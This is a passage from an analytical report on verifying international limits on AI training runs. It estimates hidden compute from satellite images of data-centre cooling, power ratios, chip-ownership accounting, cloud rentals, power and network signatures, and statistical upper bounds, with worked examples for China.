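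The errors found in practice are smaller. In two cases the team learned the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. Where the team had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But the largest error was higher at first, and the team then adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the comparison partly tests how well the model fits data used to tune it. Publishing estimates for new sites before the owners disclose the true figures would be a more convincing test.

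Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first took the units at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, four times the current figure for the first building. The team noticed because 1.5 GW was absurd for a building of that size, but an error of 50% would probably have looked reasonable.

The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects designs like this to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. For now, an unknown site of this kind would lack the obvious outdoor fans that analysts rely on most.

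### How much of the world's computing power has a known address

At launch, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100e, a share that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put at roughly 15%. The database now has 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the AI computing power in use. The 90% interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, because the estimate depends on the uncertain world total as well as on what each site holds.

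The located share of computing capacity has tripled in thirteen months, but the amount with no known location has probably grown too. The five largest sites in the database average about 0.9 kW per H100e, and at that rate 15.7 GW is roughly 17 million H100e. If that is 46% of the total, some 20 million more are at unknown locations, compared with 12.5 million in November 2025. Even at 79% coverage, nearly 5 million H100e would have no known location, enough for 16 reference runs at once. Most of them are surely in ordinary data centres that nobody has had time to catalogue.

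Small sites make up an unknown part of the remainder. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 MW when complete, though it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. It warns that the many smaller sites could together hold significant computing power. A developer could split the reference run across four 75 MW buildings, or spread it over a year at a single site and stay under 100 MW.

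Finding a site doesn't always reveal who owns its chips. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 3* lists an operating data centre in Virginia with 144 MW of IT power and about 175,000 H100e, but the owner of the chips is unknown. Those chips could complete the reference run in about 166 days.

Epoch AI argues that large data centres can be found because their chillers are so hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about searching without a known location. It points out that the buildings may be too generic to recognise, that cooling equipment varies between companies and countries, and that recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Both can be right, since a chiller may be visible in an image that nobody has bought or had a reason to examine. Epoch AI's record supports the more cautious view, because it found most of its sites through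 mentions by companies, journalists or local authorities, which the builders of a secret site would try to prevent.

Once analysts know a location, the evidence is much better. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced the start of work on 15 October 2024, and a satellite image from the day before shows disturbed ground at the site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that even the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Satellite images work well for catching this kind of false statement because construction takes many months and covers a lot of ground.

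### Telling whether a building is running

A finished building may still be empty, and thermal imaging is the obvious way to check. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. That should be enough to separate the data halls on a campus from the chillers and the substation. The Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

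A thermal image, however, records only the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, and a data centre gets rid of most of its heat by warming air or evaporating water. Suppose a 300 MW site covers 20 hectares and its surfaces average 37 °C when the surroundings are at 27 °C. By the standard law for thermal radiation, each square metre gives off about 64 watts more than the ground nearby, or 13 MW for the whole site. The other 287 MW leaves in warm air or water vapour. Wind, sunshine and roofing materials can change surface temperatures by several degrees, so the image is far better for telling which buildings are running than for measuring how much power they use.

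Heat doesn't show what the computers are used for. SatVu has produced a thermal image of a data centre at Rockdale, Texas, a town known for one of the largest bitcoin mines in the United States. Mining chips can't train AI models, but a megawatt of them gives off as much heat as a megawatt of GPUs. A single image can't indicate the workload, though changes in power use over time may indicate something about it.

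Ordinary images can also show activity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, looked for signs of it at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above at least one cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts" around them. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each colour.

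The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it has far fewer cooling towers, too few for powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense cooling and an estimated 286 MW of IT capacity. Three showed signs of operation, and the fourth was complete but apparently not yet in use.

Satellite images could not show how full the racks were. Local reports put rack occupancy in the Horinger area at about 76%, and Epoch AI reduced the capacity of all the buildings accordingly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW for the three working buildings, and the fourth would bring the total to 216 MW. Assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to use, Cottier and Bye inferred that the working buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They estimate that these amount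 to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

With 81,000 H100e, the reference run would take about a year. It would take under seven months at the top of the range and more than two years at the bottom. These estimates are for a site with a known owner, several high-resolution images and published details about its racks. An analyst would have less information about an anonymous building.

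In Epoch AI's search of China's main data-centre hubs, Cottier and Bye concluded that only two of the sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This seems to conflict with Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100e, six times as many as Horinger has. Perhaps much of the gigawatt is planned capacity that isn't in use yet. If all of it is running, the search missed a very large site that its owner had announced.

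### From megawatts to computing power

Even an exact power reading would leave the number of H100e very uncertain. The figures below show IT power divided by computing power for sites already running, based on Epoch AI's current listings. The figures for Lake Mariner and Wuhu come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
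| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPUv7 | 210 | 293,000 | 0.72 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Mostly Nvidia B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Google Omaha | Several generations of TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Huawei Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |
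| Huawei Wuhu | Ascend and Nvidia H20 | 197 | 53,000 | 3.72 |

The ratio varies fivefold across the table, so one kilowatt per H100e is not a safe rule, even though the five largest sites in the database all lie between 0.81 and 1.27. A site with 300 MW of IT power could hold 420,000 H100e with Lake Mariner's chips, or 81,000 with Wuhu's. If the power estimate may also be off by a factor of 1.4, the range widens to 58,000–590,000.

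Theorists could calculate LEP's conversion factor, the ratio of neutrino to charged-lepton width, to about 0.04%. If they had known only that each type of neutrino adds between 100 and 500 MeV to the Z's width, the measured invisible width of 499 MeV would have been consistent with anywhere from one to five types.

Most of the ratios in the table follow from the chips that Epoch AI believes a site has, and new information about the chips can greatly change an estimate. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Wuhu's computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, because it now thought the site had fewer 910Cs and a large number of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW. A week earlier, it had named Meta as the likely owner of the Cedar Rapids site and changed the expected mix of chips to match.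 That cut the site's projected computing power from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, a difference of nearly five reference runs, without changing its projected power.

Power works better as an upper limit on a site's computing capacity. If a building can't draw or cool more than 20 MW, even chips as efficient as Lake Mariner's would give it only about 28,000 H100e, and a verifier could rule out a 100-day reference run there without knowing what was inside. But the limit has to rise as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 MW for 5.2 million H100e, or 0.39 kW per H100e, and Google Omaha as a whole should reach 0.44 kW per H100e in 2028.

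The Omaha campus shows how quickly this happens, because Epoch AI lists each building there at 79 MW. The first, which opened in 2024, holds about 40,000 H100e. The third opened in mid-2026 and added 111,000. The fifth, due in July 2028, should add about 401,000, ten times as many as the first for the same power. With chips like the fifth building's, the reference run would need about 57 MW, less than one of these buildings draws and well below the size at which Epoch AI starts to miss sites.

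## Telling training from the other things chips do

A verifier who knew exactly how many chips were in every building and how much power they drew still couldn't tell how many training runs were under way, because the same chips can train a model, answer users' questions, run small experiments or choose which advertisements people see. At LEP, physicists could calculate from theory how often a Z boson should decay in each way. About 3.4% of decays should produce an electron and a positron, so a measured share of 4% would have shown that something was wrong. A verifier has no such prediction for the share of a company's chips that should be training models, and the company can change that share from one day to the next.

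In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use them to train frontier models. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Even with an exact count of the cluster's chips, an observer could not have ruled out a run three times as large.

### Who uses the chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million running worldwide. In September it published figures for five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

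| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | A rough share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo crediting it with 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | A rough share of Meta's chips |
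| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its Memphis sites |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The remaining 9.9 million, or 62% of the running total, have no published breakdown by user and would be enough for 34 reference runs at once. Epoch AI's likely candidates for the rest include smaller AI developers, companies running freely available models, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Recommender systems make it harder to separate training from other uses because companies also train them on thousands of chips, which counts as a training run under the treaty draft's definition.

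Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosure, after small adjustments, to 1,950 MW of IT power. If all of that had gone to H100s, at 1,453 watts each including server and network, OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If it had all gone to the newer GB200s, the figure would have been 2.4 million. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, which gives 1.74 million. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, is close at 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, though, the spending method gave a result about a third higher than the power method.

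The evidence for DeepMind is much weaker. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for paying customers, and some of the other half ranks search results and advertisements. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips between 32% and 67%, a difference of about 1.2 million H100e, or four reference runs. Epoch AI's split for Meta rests partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast.

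Even a correct total for a developer's chips combines those used for research, training and serving users, and includes idle rented chips. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The research half would be roughly 870,000 H100e, three times what the reference run needs. But in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released, so the total can't show whether a large run took place.

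The split also varies a lot from place to place. ChinaTalk estimated that 237,000 H100e running continuously could handle all of China's inference, about a twelfth of the 2.8 million it thought the country's AI work required. The true share is probably higher, because real services need spare chips for busy hours. Even so, a verifier who applied OpenAI's ratio to China, or the reverse, could be wrong by several reference runs.

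### Rented chips

Renting separates the owner of a chip from its user. Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but they can rent them from cloud providers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

The range is so wide because its upper end counts every chip Chinese customers could have rented, while its lower end counts only the rentals journalists have reported. For the upper end, King started with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted chips that had gone to China or to companies without a cloud business, along with those that American AI labs use. That left about 11 million, which King reduced to 9 million after a closer look at the unassigned "Other" buyers. This figure assumes that nobody else wanted to rent any of these chips. Cloud providers may keep track of the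 real figure, but they don't publish it or, as far as King knows, give it to the US government.

King thinks the truth is probably near the lower end. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) describes a more recent study by the Institute for Progress, which estimates China's remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That access may already be changing faster than the study estimates. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in November Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips before Washington could tighten the rules.

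Some of these rented chips are evidently training models. Data-centre workers told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many of the country's AI companies now train models abroad and run them at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had used a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to train its models. The US export-control agency then began to map such rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Kratsios is right, a chip balance would not have revealed the training, because Nvidia would have recorded the sale and the Thai data centre would have declared its chips, leaving a residual of zero.

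### What training looks like on a power meter

In a typical large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, the groups have to combine their results before any of them can continue, so the chips draw much less power while they wait than while they calculate. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster may shed 80% to 95% of its load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its load changes over minutes or hours.

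*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives figures for the H100. When a chip goes from idling at about 100 watts to its full 700, the load on the grid rises by 667 watts, including losses in the power supply. If 100,000 chips do this together, the load swings by 67 MW. The 290,000 H100s of the reference run would swing it by 193 MW, about a quarter of San Diego's average consumption. These swings are maximums because they assume every chip drops to idle at the same moment.

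The available measurements come from much smaller systems. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes power readings from eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The load varied considerably, and single servers sometimes dipped, probably while waiting for results from the others. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) covers fine-tuning a model of the same size on different numbers of servers. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as they should if the servers work in step. Fluctuations from unrelated jobs partly cancel, so they grow only as the square root of the number of servers. Going from one server to 10,000 would make the fluctuations 10,000 times as large for a synchronised job, but only 100 times as large for unrelated jobs. If this pattern holds at full scale, the largest runs should be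 the easiest to recognise.

Inference is harder to characterise. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes that inference is small, intermittent and confined to separate low-power equipment. That doesn't fit a company that devotes some 870,000 H100e to it. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a public collection of measured traces for both fine-tuning and inference, shows that the power pattern depends on the model, the hardware and the serving settings, so a verifier can't compare a site with one standard pattern for inference. Some training also looks like inference, because reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers.

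A fast meter at the substation could record these swings without anyone entering the site, if the grid company agreed. It would need to take more than six readings a second to follow the fastest swings, which repeat about three times a second. A half-hourly billing meter would show a flat line because it averages over hundreds of training steps. A satellite's thermal camera would also show a flat line, because roofs and cooling water don't change temperature that quickly.

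But operators have good reasons to remove the swings, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. EasyRider is a design for smoothing them. A steady load at the substation is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training. To measure the original swings, a verifier has to put meters inside the building, between the smoothing equipment and the chips.

### Network traffic and customer records

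Synchronised training also produces distinctive network traffic. After each step, the copies of the model exchange an amount of data comparable to the model's size, which is about two terabytes for a trillion parameters at two bytes each. Chips that serve different users don't need to exchange this data, although a model too big for one chip requires heavy traffic within each group of chips that runs it. Measuring this traffic independently requires devices on the site's internal network. Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign some networking hardware to capture everything that passes between chips. If the data is encrypted, the verifier would also need the key to check its contents.

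When the chips are rented, the cloud provider already has much of this information. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers normally record: the customer's identity, the hardware they use and for how long, its energy consumption, and the amount of data moving between servers. Providers don't normally see the customer's code or training data.

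Seferis and Fist would classify each job by its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds would be classed as training, and a job that exceeds at least one as "potentially training". They argue that a customer can't get below the thresholds by disguising a job, because fake activity only adds to what the provider measures.

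The method's weakness is that it would flag many jobs that aren't training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, counted at the chips' theoretical speed. A service that only answers questions would pass that in 28 hours on 10,000 H100s. The method therefore gives inspectors a list of customers to look into, and Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. They support the method by reasoning about possible evasions rather than testing it on real frontier jobs, and they note that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent such jobs.

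A verifier can use customer records without visiting the site, but has to trust the provider. The records are most useful when the provider has no stake in its customer's work, and least useful when a company trains on its own chips, as Google and SpaceXAI do. They are also hard to get at present. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use rented chips unless a rule makes providers identify their customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, could lead to such a rule. The bill would treat remote access as an export, and regulations under it would require providers to check both buyers and end users (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

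### Compute accounting inside one building

Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all the computing at a site that inspectors can enter. Sensors measure how much computing the chips do over some period. The owner declares the jobs the chips ran and hands over the code, data and results under strict confidentiality. The verifier then reruns random parts of those jobs on a small cluster that both sides guard, to check that the owner did the declared work. Finally, the declared jobs have to add up to the measured total, which is LEP's consistency check applied inside one building.

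The difficulty is that no sensor counts operations directly. Baker and colleagues describe three ways around this.

The simplest is to count the hours that chips were active, and work out how many hours the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the owner declares a job of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50% utilisation the job needs only 5.6 million chip-hours, leaving 1.6 million unexplained. The owner may have been honest but inefficient, since a utilisation of 39% would account for every hour. Or the owner may have reached 50% and used the remaining time for a secret run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the treaty draft's limit. To rule out a secret run, the verifier has to assume a high utilisation, but then honest but inefficient owners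 fail the test. Baker and colleagues suggest giving those owners technical help to become more efficient.

A second approach estimates the number of operations by multiplying a chip's electricity use by the operations it performs per joule, but that rate changes with the type of arithmetic, the clock speed and the temperature. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to avoid storing the results. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass (the stage in which the model makes its predictions), the chips do about a third more operations than the job requires. A verifier who ignores this will suspect an honest developer, but allowing for it lets a dishonest developer skip the repetition and use a quarter of the measured operations for hidden work.

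The third approach compares each chip's power and network patterns, hour by hour, with those the declared jobs should produce. It could detect a change of method that the other two would miss. But an owner might find a way to finish a declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and use the time saved for something else.

A verifier can tolerate much larger errors when checking one campus than when checking the world total. At a campus of a million H100e, roughly the size of Stargate Abilene, a verifier who measured a residual of zero could exclude a 100-day reference run with a standard error as large as about 17%. For the 2025 world stock, the limit was 0.9%. The advantage disappears if a developer spreads the run over several campuses, or if the verifier makes the same mistake about utilisation at all of them. A 17% error across 20 million H100e is 3.4 million H100e,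 or nearly twelve reference runs.

Ordinary electricity meters can already measure a whole building, or the supply to each server. Other parts of the scheme still need research, or don't yet exist in a form that both sides could trust:

- sensors precise enough to follow single chips, which might mean altering the servers and installing millions of devices
- server enclosures that nobody can open or bypass without being noticed
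- the jointly guarded clusters for re-running declared jobs
- a reliable way to predict the best possible utilisation of a job, and its power pattern, from its code
- tests for code and data that someone has designed to pass a partial re-run without doing the original work

Data centres also run non-AI jobs, such as weather simulations, and each kind would need its own check or have to move to other chips. Baker and colleagues think all of these problems have plausible solutions, but expect that until researchers make substantial progress on them, a determined state could probably get around the sensors.

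## Computing an upper limit from the evidence

A residual is never exactly right, so a verifier who wants an upper limit has to add a margin for error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% limit is

upper limit = residual + 1.645 × σ

where σ is the standard error of the whole balance. With a residual of zero and σ at 2 million H100e, the limit is 3.29 million. If that many H100e really were hidden, errors would bring the measured residual down to zero or below only one time in twenty.

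The formula works poorly when the residual is negative, which happens if a verifier credits companies with more chips than the factories made. At −2 million it gives a limit of 1.29 million, which is stricter than the limit for a residual of zero even though the accounts are worse. At −4 million it gives an impossible limit below zero. One remedy is to consider only amounts from zero upwards, treat them all as equally likely beforehand, and find the amount that the hidden compute has a 95% chance of being below. The limits are then 3.9 million for a residual of zero, 2.8 million for −2 million and 2.1 million for −4 million. The LEP experiments treated the shortfall in their invisible width in a similar way.

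Any such limit depends on an accurate σ. If the true error is twice the stated one, a "95%" limit holds only about 79% of the time. LEP's beam-beam bias shows that a hidden error can exceed the stated one.

### The world at the end of 2025

This example uses the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and assumes an error of 10% in the balance. The 10% is illustrative, so the table varies it. The third column is for the case where the verifier has accounted for every chip. The last column uses the 4.5 million H100e that remained after Koopmanschap and Barten subtracted the chips with a known owner.

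| Error | σ (H100e) | Limit if the residual is zero | Limit if the residual is 4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 million | 1.6 million (6 reference runs) | 6.1 million (21) |
| 10% | 2 million | 3.3 million (11) | 7.8 million (27) |
| 15% | 3 million | 4.9 million (17) | 9.4 million (33) |
| 20% | 4 million | 6.6 million (23) | 11.1 million (38) |

With perfect accounts and a 10% error, the evidence would still allow eleven reference runs at once. It would exclude a single hidden project of 4 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind had combined at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough bound of a million H100e would be a 95% limit only if the residual were zero and the error about 3%.

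Is 10% reasonable? Nobody has published an error for the whole balance, but mistakes and disagreements that have already come to light give some idea of its size. Here each one stands in for one standard error:

| Part of the balance | Size (H100e) | Where the size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales | 850,000 | Epoch AI's model against Jensen Huang's figures |
| Amazon's chips | 730,000 | Epoch AI's estimate against Amazon's count |
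| Huawei's output | 400,000 | SemiAnalysis against the US Commerce Department |
| Designers left out of the data | 580,000 | The spread of an amount anywhere between zero and 2 million |
| Sorting chips by owner | 1,000,000 | The double counting of Oracle's chips |

If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 1.66 million H100e, or 8% of the stock. If they all go in the same direction, they add up to 3.56 million, or 18%. With a residual of zero, the upper limits in these two cases would be 2.7 million and 5.9 million, or nine and twenty reference runs. Epoch AI has since corrected some of these mistakes, so the error budget is a guess at how large the undiscovered ones might be. A full calculation would also add about a million to the residual for the designers whose chips the sales total leaves out.

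### Errors that move together

Whether errors are independent matters as much as how large they are. Suppose a verifier estimates one site's computing power in several ways, each with an error σ, and averages the results. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has an error of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

A power meter, a chiller count and a thermal image all reflect the same flow of energy, and the verifier converts each into a chip count using the same assumed efficiency, so their errors are correlated. If each estimate is off by 40% and the correlation between errors is 0.8, averaging all three reduces the error only to 37%, compared with 23% if the errors were independent.

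Estimates of sites and estimates of chips aren't fully independent either. Epoch AI usually infers the chips at a site from its owner and opening date, and it used two campuses to estimate how many chips Amazon had. For OpenAI, it combined disclosed power with the mix of chips in Nvidia's sales. If it has that mix wrong, its estimate of OpenAI's chips could still match Nvidia's shipments.

Errors shared by both numbers in a subtraction can also cancel. Suppose Epoch AI overestimates chip prices, so the true number of chips is 10% higher than its estimate. The total should then be 22.2 million instead of 20.2 million. Epoch AI mostly traces chips to owners by dividing up the same sales, so the number with a known owner should also rise, from 15.7 million to about 17.3 million. The residual rises only from 4.5 million to about 4.9 million.

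This makes the residual look more reliable than it is. If the owners now declare their true holdings of 17.3 million while the verifier still uses 20.2 million as the total, the residual falls to 2.9 million, which is 2 million below the truth. Better data on only one side of the subtraction has made the estimate worse, and an estimate that is too low can hide a run.

### When a search finds nothing

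A search for hidden sites could tighten these limits, but an empty result is informative only if the search was likely to find a site if one existed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden site. If its search would find 95% of such sites, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.6%. If it would find 50%, the chance falls to 5.3%, and if it would find 10%, to 9.1%.

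Measuring the detection rate requires testing the search on known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They take 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, as the size below which satellite searches may fail. But a method that finds ten sites out of ten could still have a true detection rate of 74%, and it takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%.

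Deliberate concealment lowers the rate further. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if their builders are hiding them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. If the chips were H100s, 58 such clusters would be enough for the reference run, ignoring losses from spreading the work out. An unsuccessful search for sites of that size barely changes the limit from the chip balance.

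Random inspections have the advantage that inspectors can calculate the detection rate in advance. With N candidate buildings, k hidden sites among them and n randomly chosen visits, the chance of finding at least one site is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Parshall applies this to training runs split among American businesses in groups of 16 H100s. Each group draws about 26 kW with cooling, and roughly 235,000 commercial and industrial sites use enough electricity to hide one. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would take about 130 groups. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of those sites over the two years, or about 2,700 a year.

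A bigger run is easier to catch. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 1,300 groups, and 270 visits a year are enough. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 groups, and catching it takes 24,000 visits a year, close to the 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety agency OSHA carries out annually.

These figures assume that inspectors detect every group they visit. If they miss half of the groups they visit, they need about twice as many visits. The developer could also keep the whole run at one site. Parshall finds on the order of fifty industrial sites in the United States that use enough power to conceal the 20,000 H100s of a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP. To have a 95% chance of finding the one site among fifty that hosts the run, inspectors have to visit 48 of them.

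Parshall also describes how a utility, BC Hydro, used a residual to find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites, each using roughly 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to locate the theft. It eventually cut the losses by more than 80%. BC Hydro owned the meters at both ends, but a foreign government trying the same thing would not.

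### A ceiling for China

A verifier can calculate an upper limit on the size of a run without knowing what any chip is doing, by assuming that every chip in the country worked on it. Epoch AI's comparison of smuggled with other chips implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling is 1.6 million H100e, which serves as a 95% upper limit because there is a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. Adding the two gives 2.8 million H100e.

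In 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 2.8 million H100e can perform 9.6 × 10²⁷ operations, so no run on chips in China could have exceeded about 10²⁸ FLOP in that time. This limit depends little on the 1.2 million, for which Epoch AI's article gives no range. Using the top of ChinaTalk's ranges for legal purchases and domestic production instead raises the total to 3.3 million H100e and the limit to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The developer's choices matter more, since 8-bit training would double the limit and a year-long run would raise it to 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

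The ceiling is probably far above anything China could have done, because it puts smuggled Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascends and years-old A100s into one run. It covers only chips inside China, so it doesn't limit what a Chinese company could train in Malaysia or Thailand. It is also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. At Nvidia's late-2025 pace, 4% of a year's output would be about 470,000 H100e, and more if Nvidia's sales grew.

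The ceiling cannot show that China had no hidden run, because the same 2.8 million H100e could carry out nine reference runs at once, or five if smuggling was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. To exclude one reference run, a verifier would have to account for the use of at least 90% of the 2.8 million without error, whereas a 10% error in the total changes the ceiling by 10%. The ceiling would have been enough for an agreement that only banned runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, but the treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ would have required accounting for how the chips were used.

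### ChinaTalk's two counts

In spring 2026 two writers at ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's computing power independently, one from the supply of chips and one from the demand for them. They compared results only when both had finished. Aqib Zakaria's supply count, in ChinaTalk, has four parts:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
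| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total is the sum of the four lower ends to the sum of the four upper ends, as if every error pointed the same way. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range is safer here because several rows rely on some of the same reporting and assumptions. Single news stories can also change the figures a lot. For example, the Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

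Nick Corvino's estimate of chip demand, also in ChinaTalk, starts with serving all of China's AI users, which would take 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only part of the time, and Corvino assumes 55%, so China would need about 431,000. For training, he scaled up from the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50% because he suspected under-reporting, and reached 298 million H100e-hours a year for the whole country. Each training chip provides about 2,336 useful hours a year, so training needs another 128,000 H100e.

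Corvino calls the sum, about 558,000 H100e, the floor. To estimate how many chips China has, he assumed that only 20% of the fleet is in use at any moment and divided 558,000 by 0.2, which gives 2.8 million. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. He based the 20% on conversations and on the range other people usually propose.

That last step counts idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are working, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. The working chips are the 237,000 serving users and an average of about 34,000 in training. Dividing those 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

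The two counts may measure different things. Corvino describes his result as China's stock of chips, while more than a third of Zakaria's total consists of chips rented abroad. Without rentals, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million.

Zakaria is confident only of the order of magnitude, and Corvino says they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Agreement this close is mostly luck. If each count has an error as wide as its author's range suggests, and neither is biased, the two would come within 4% of each other only about one time in fifteen. The agreement does make it less likely that either count is wrong by a factor of three or more, unless the other is wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later summarised the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, a much narrower range than the evidence supports.

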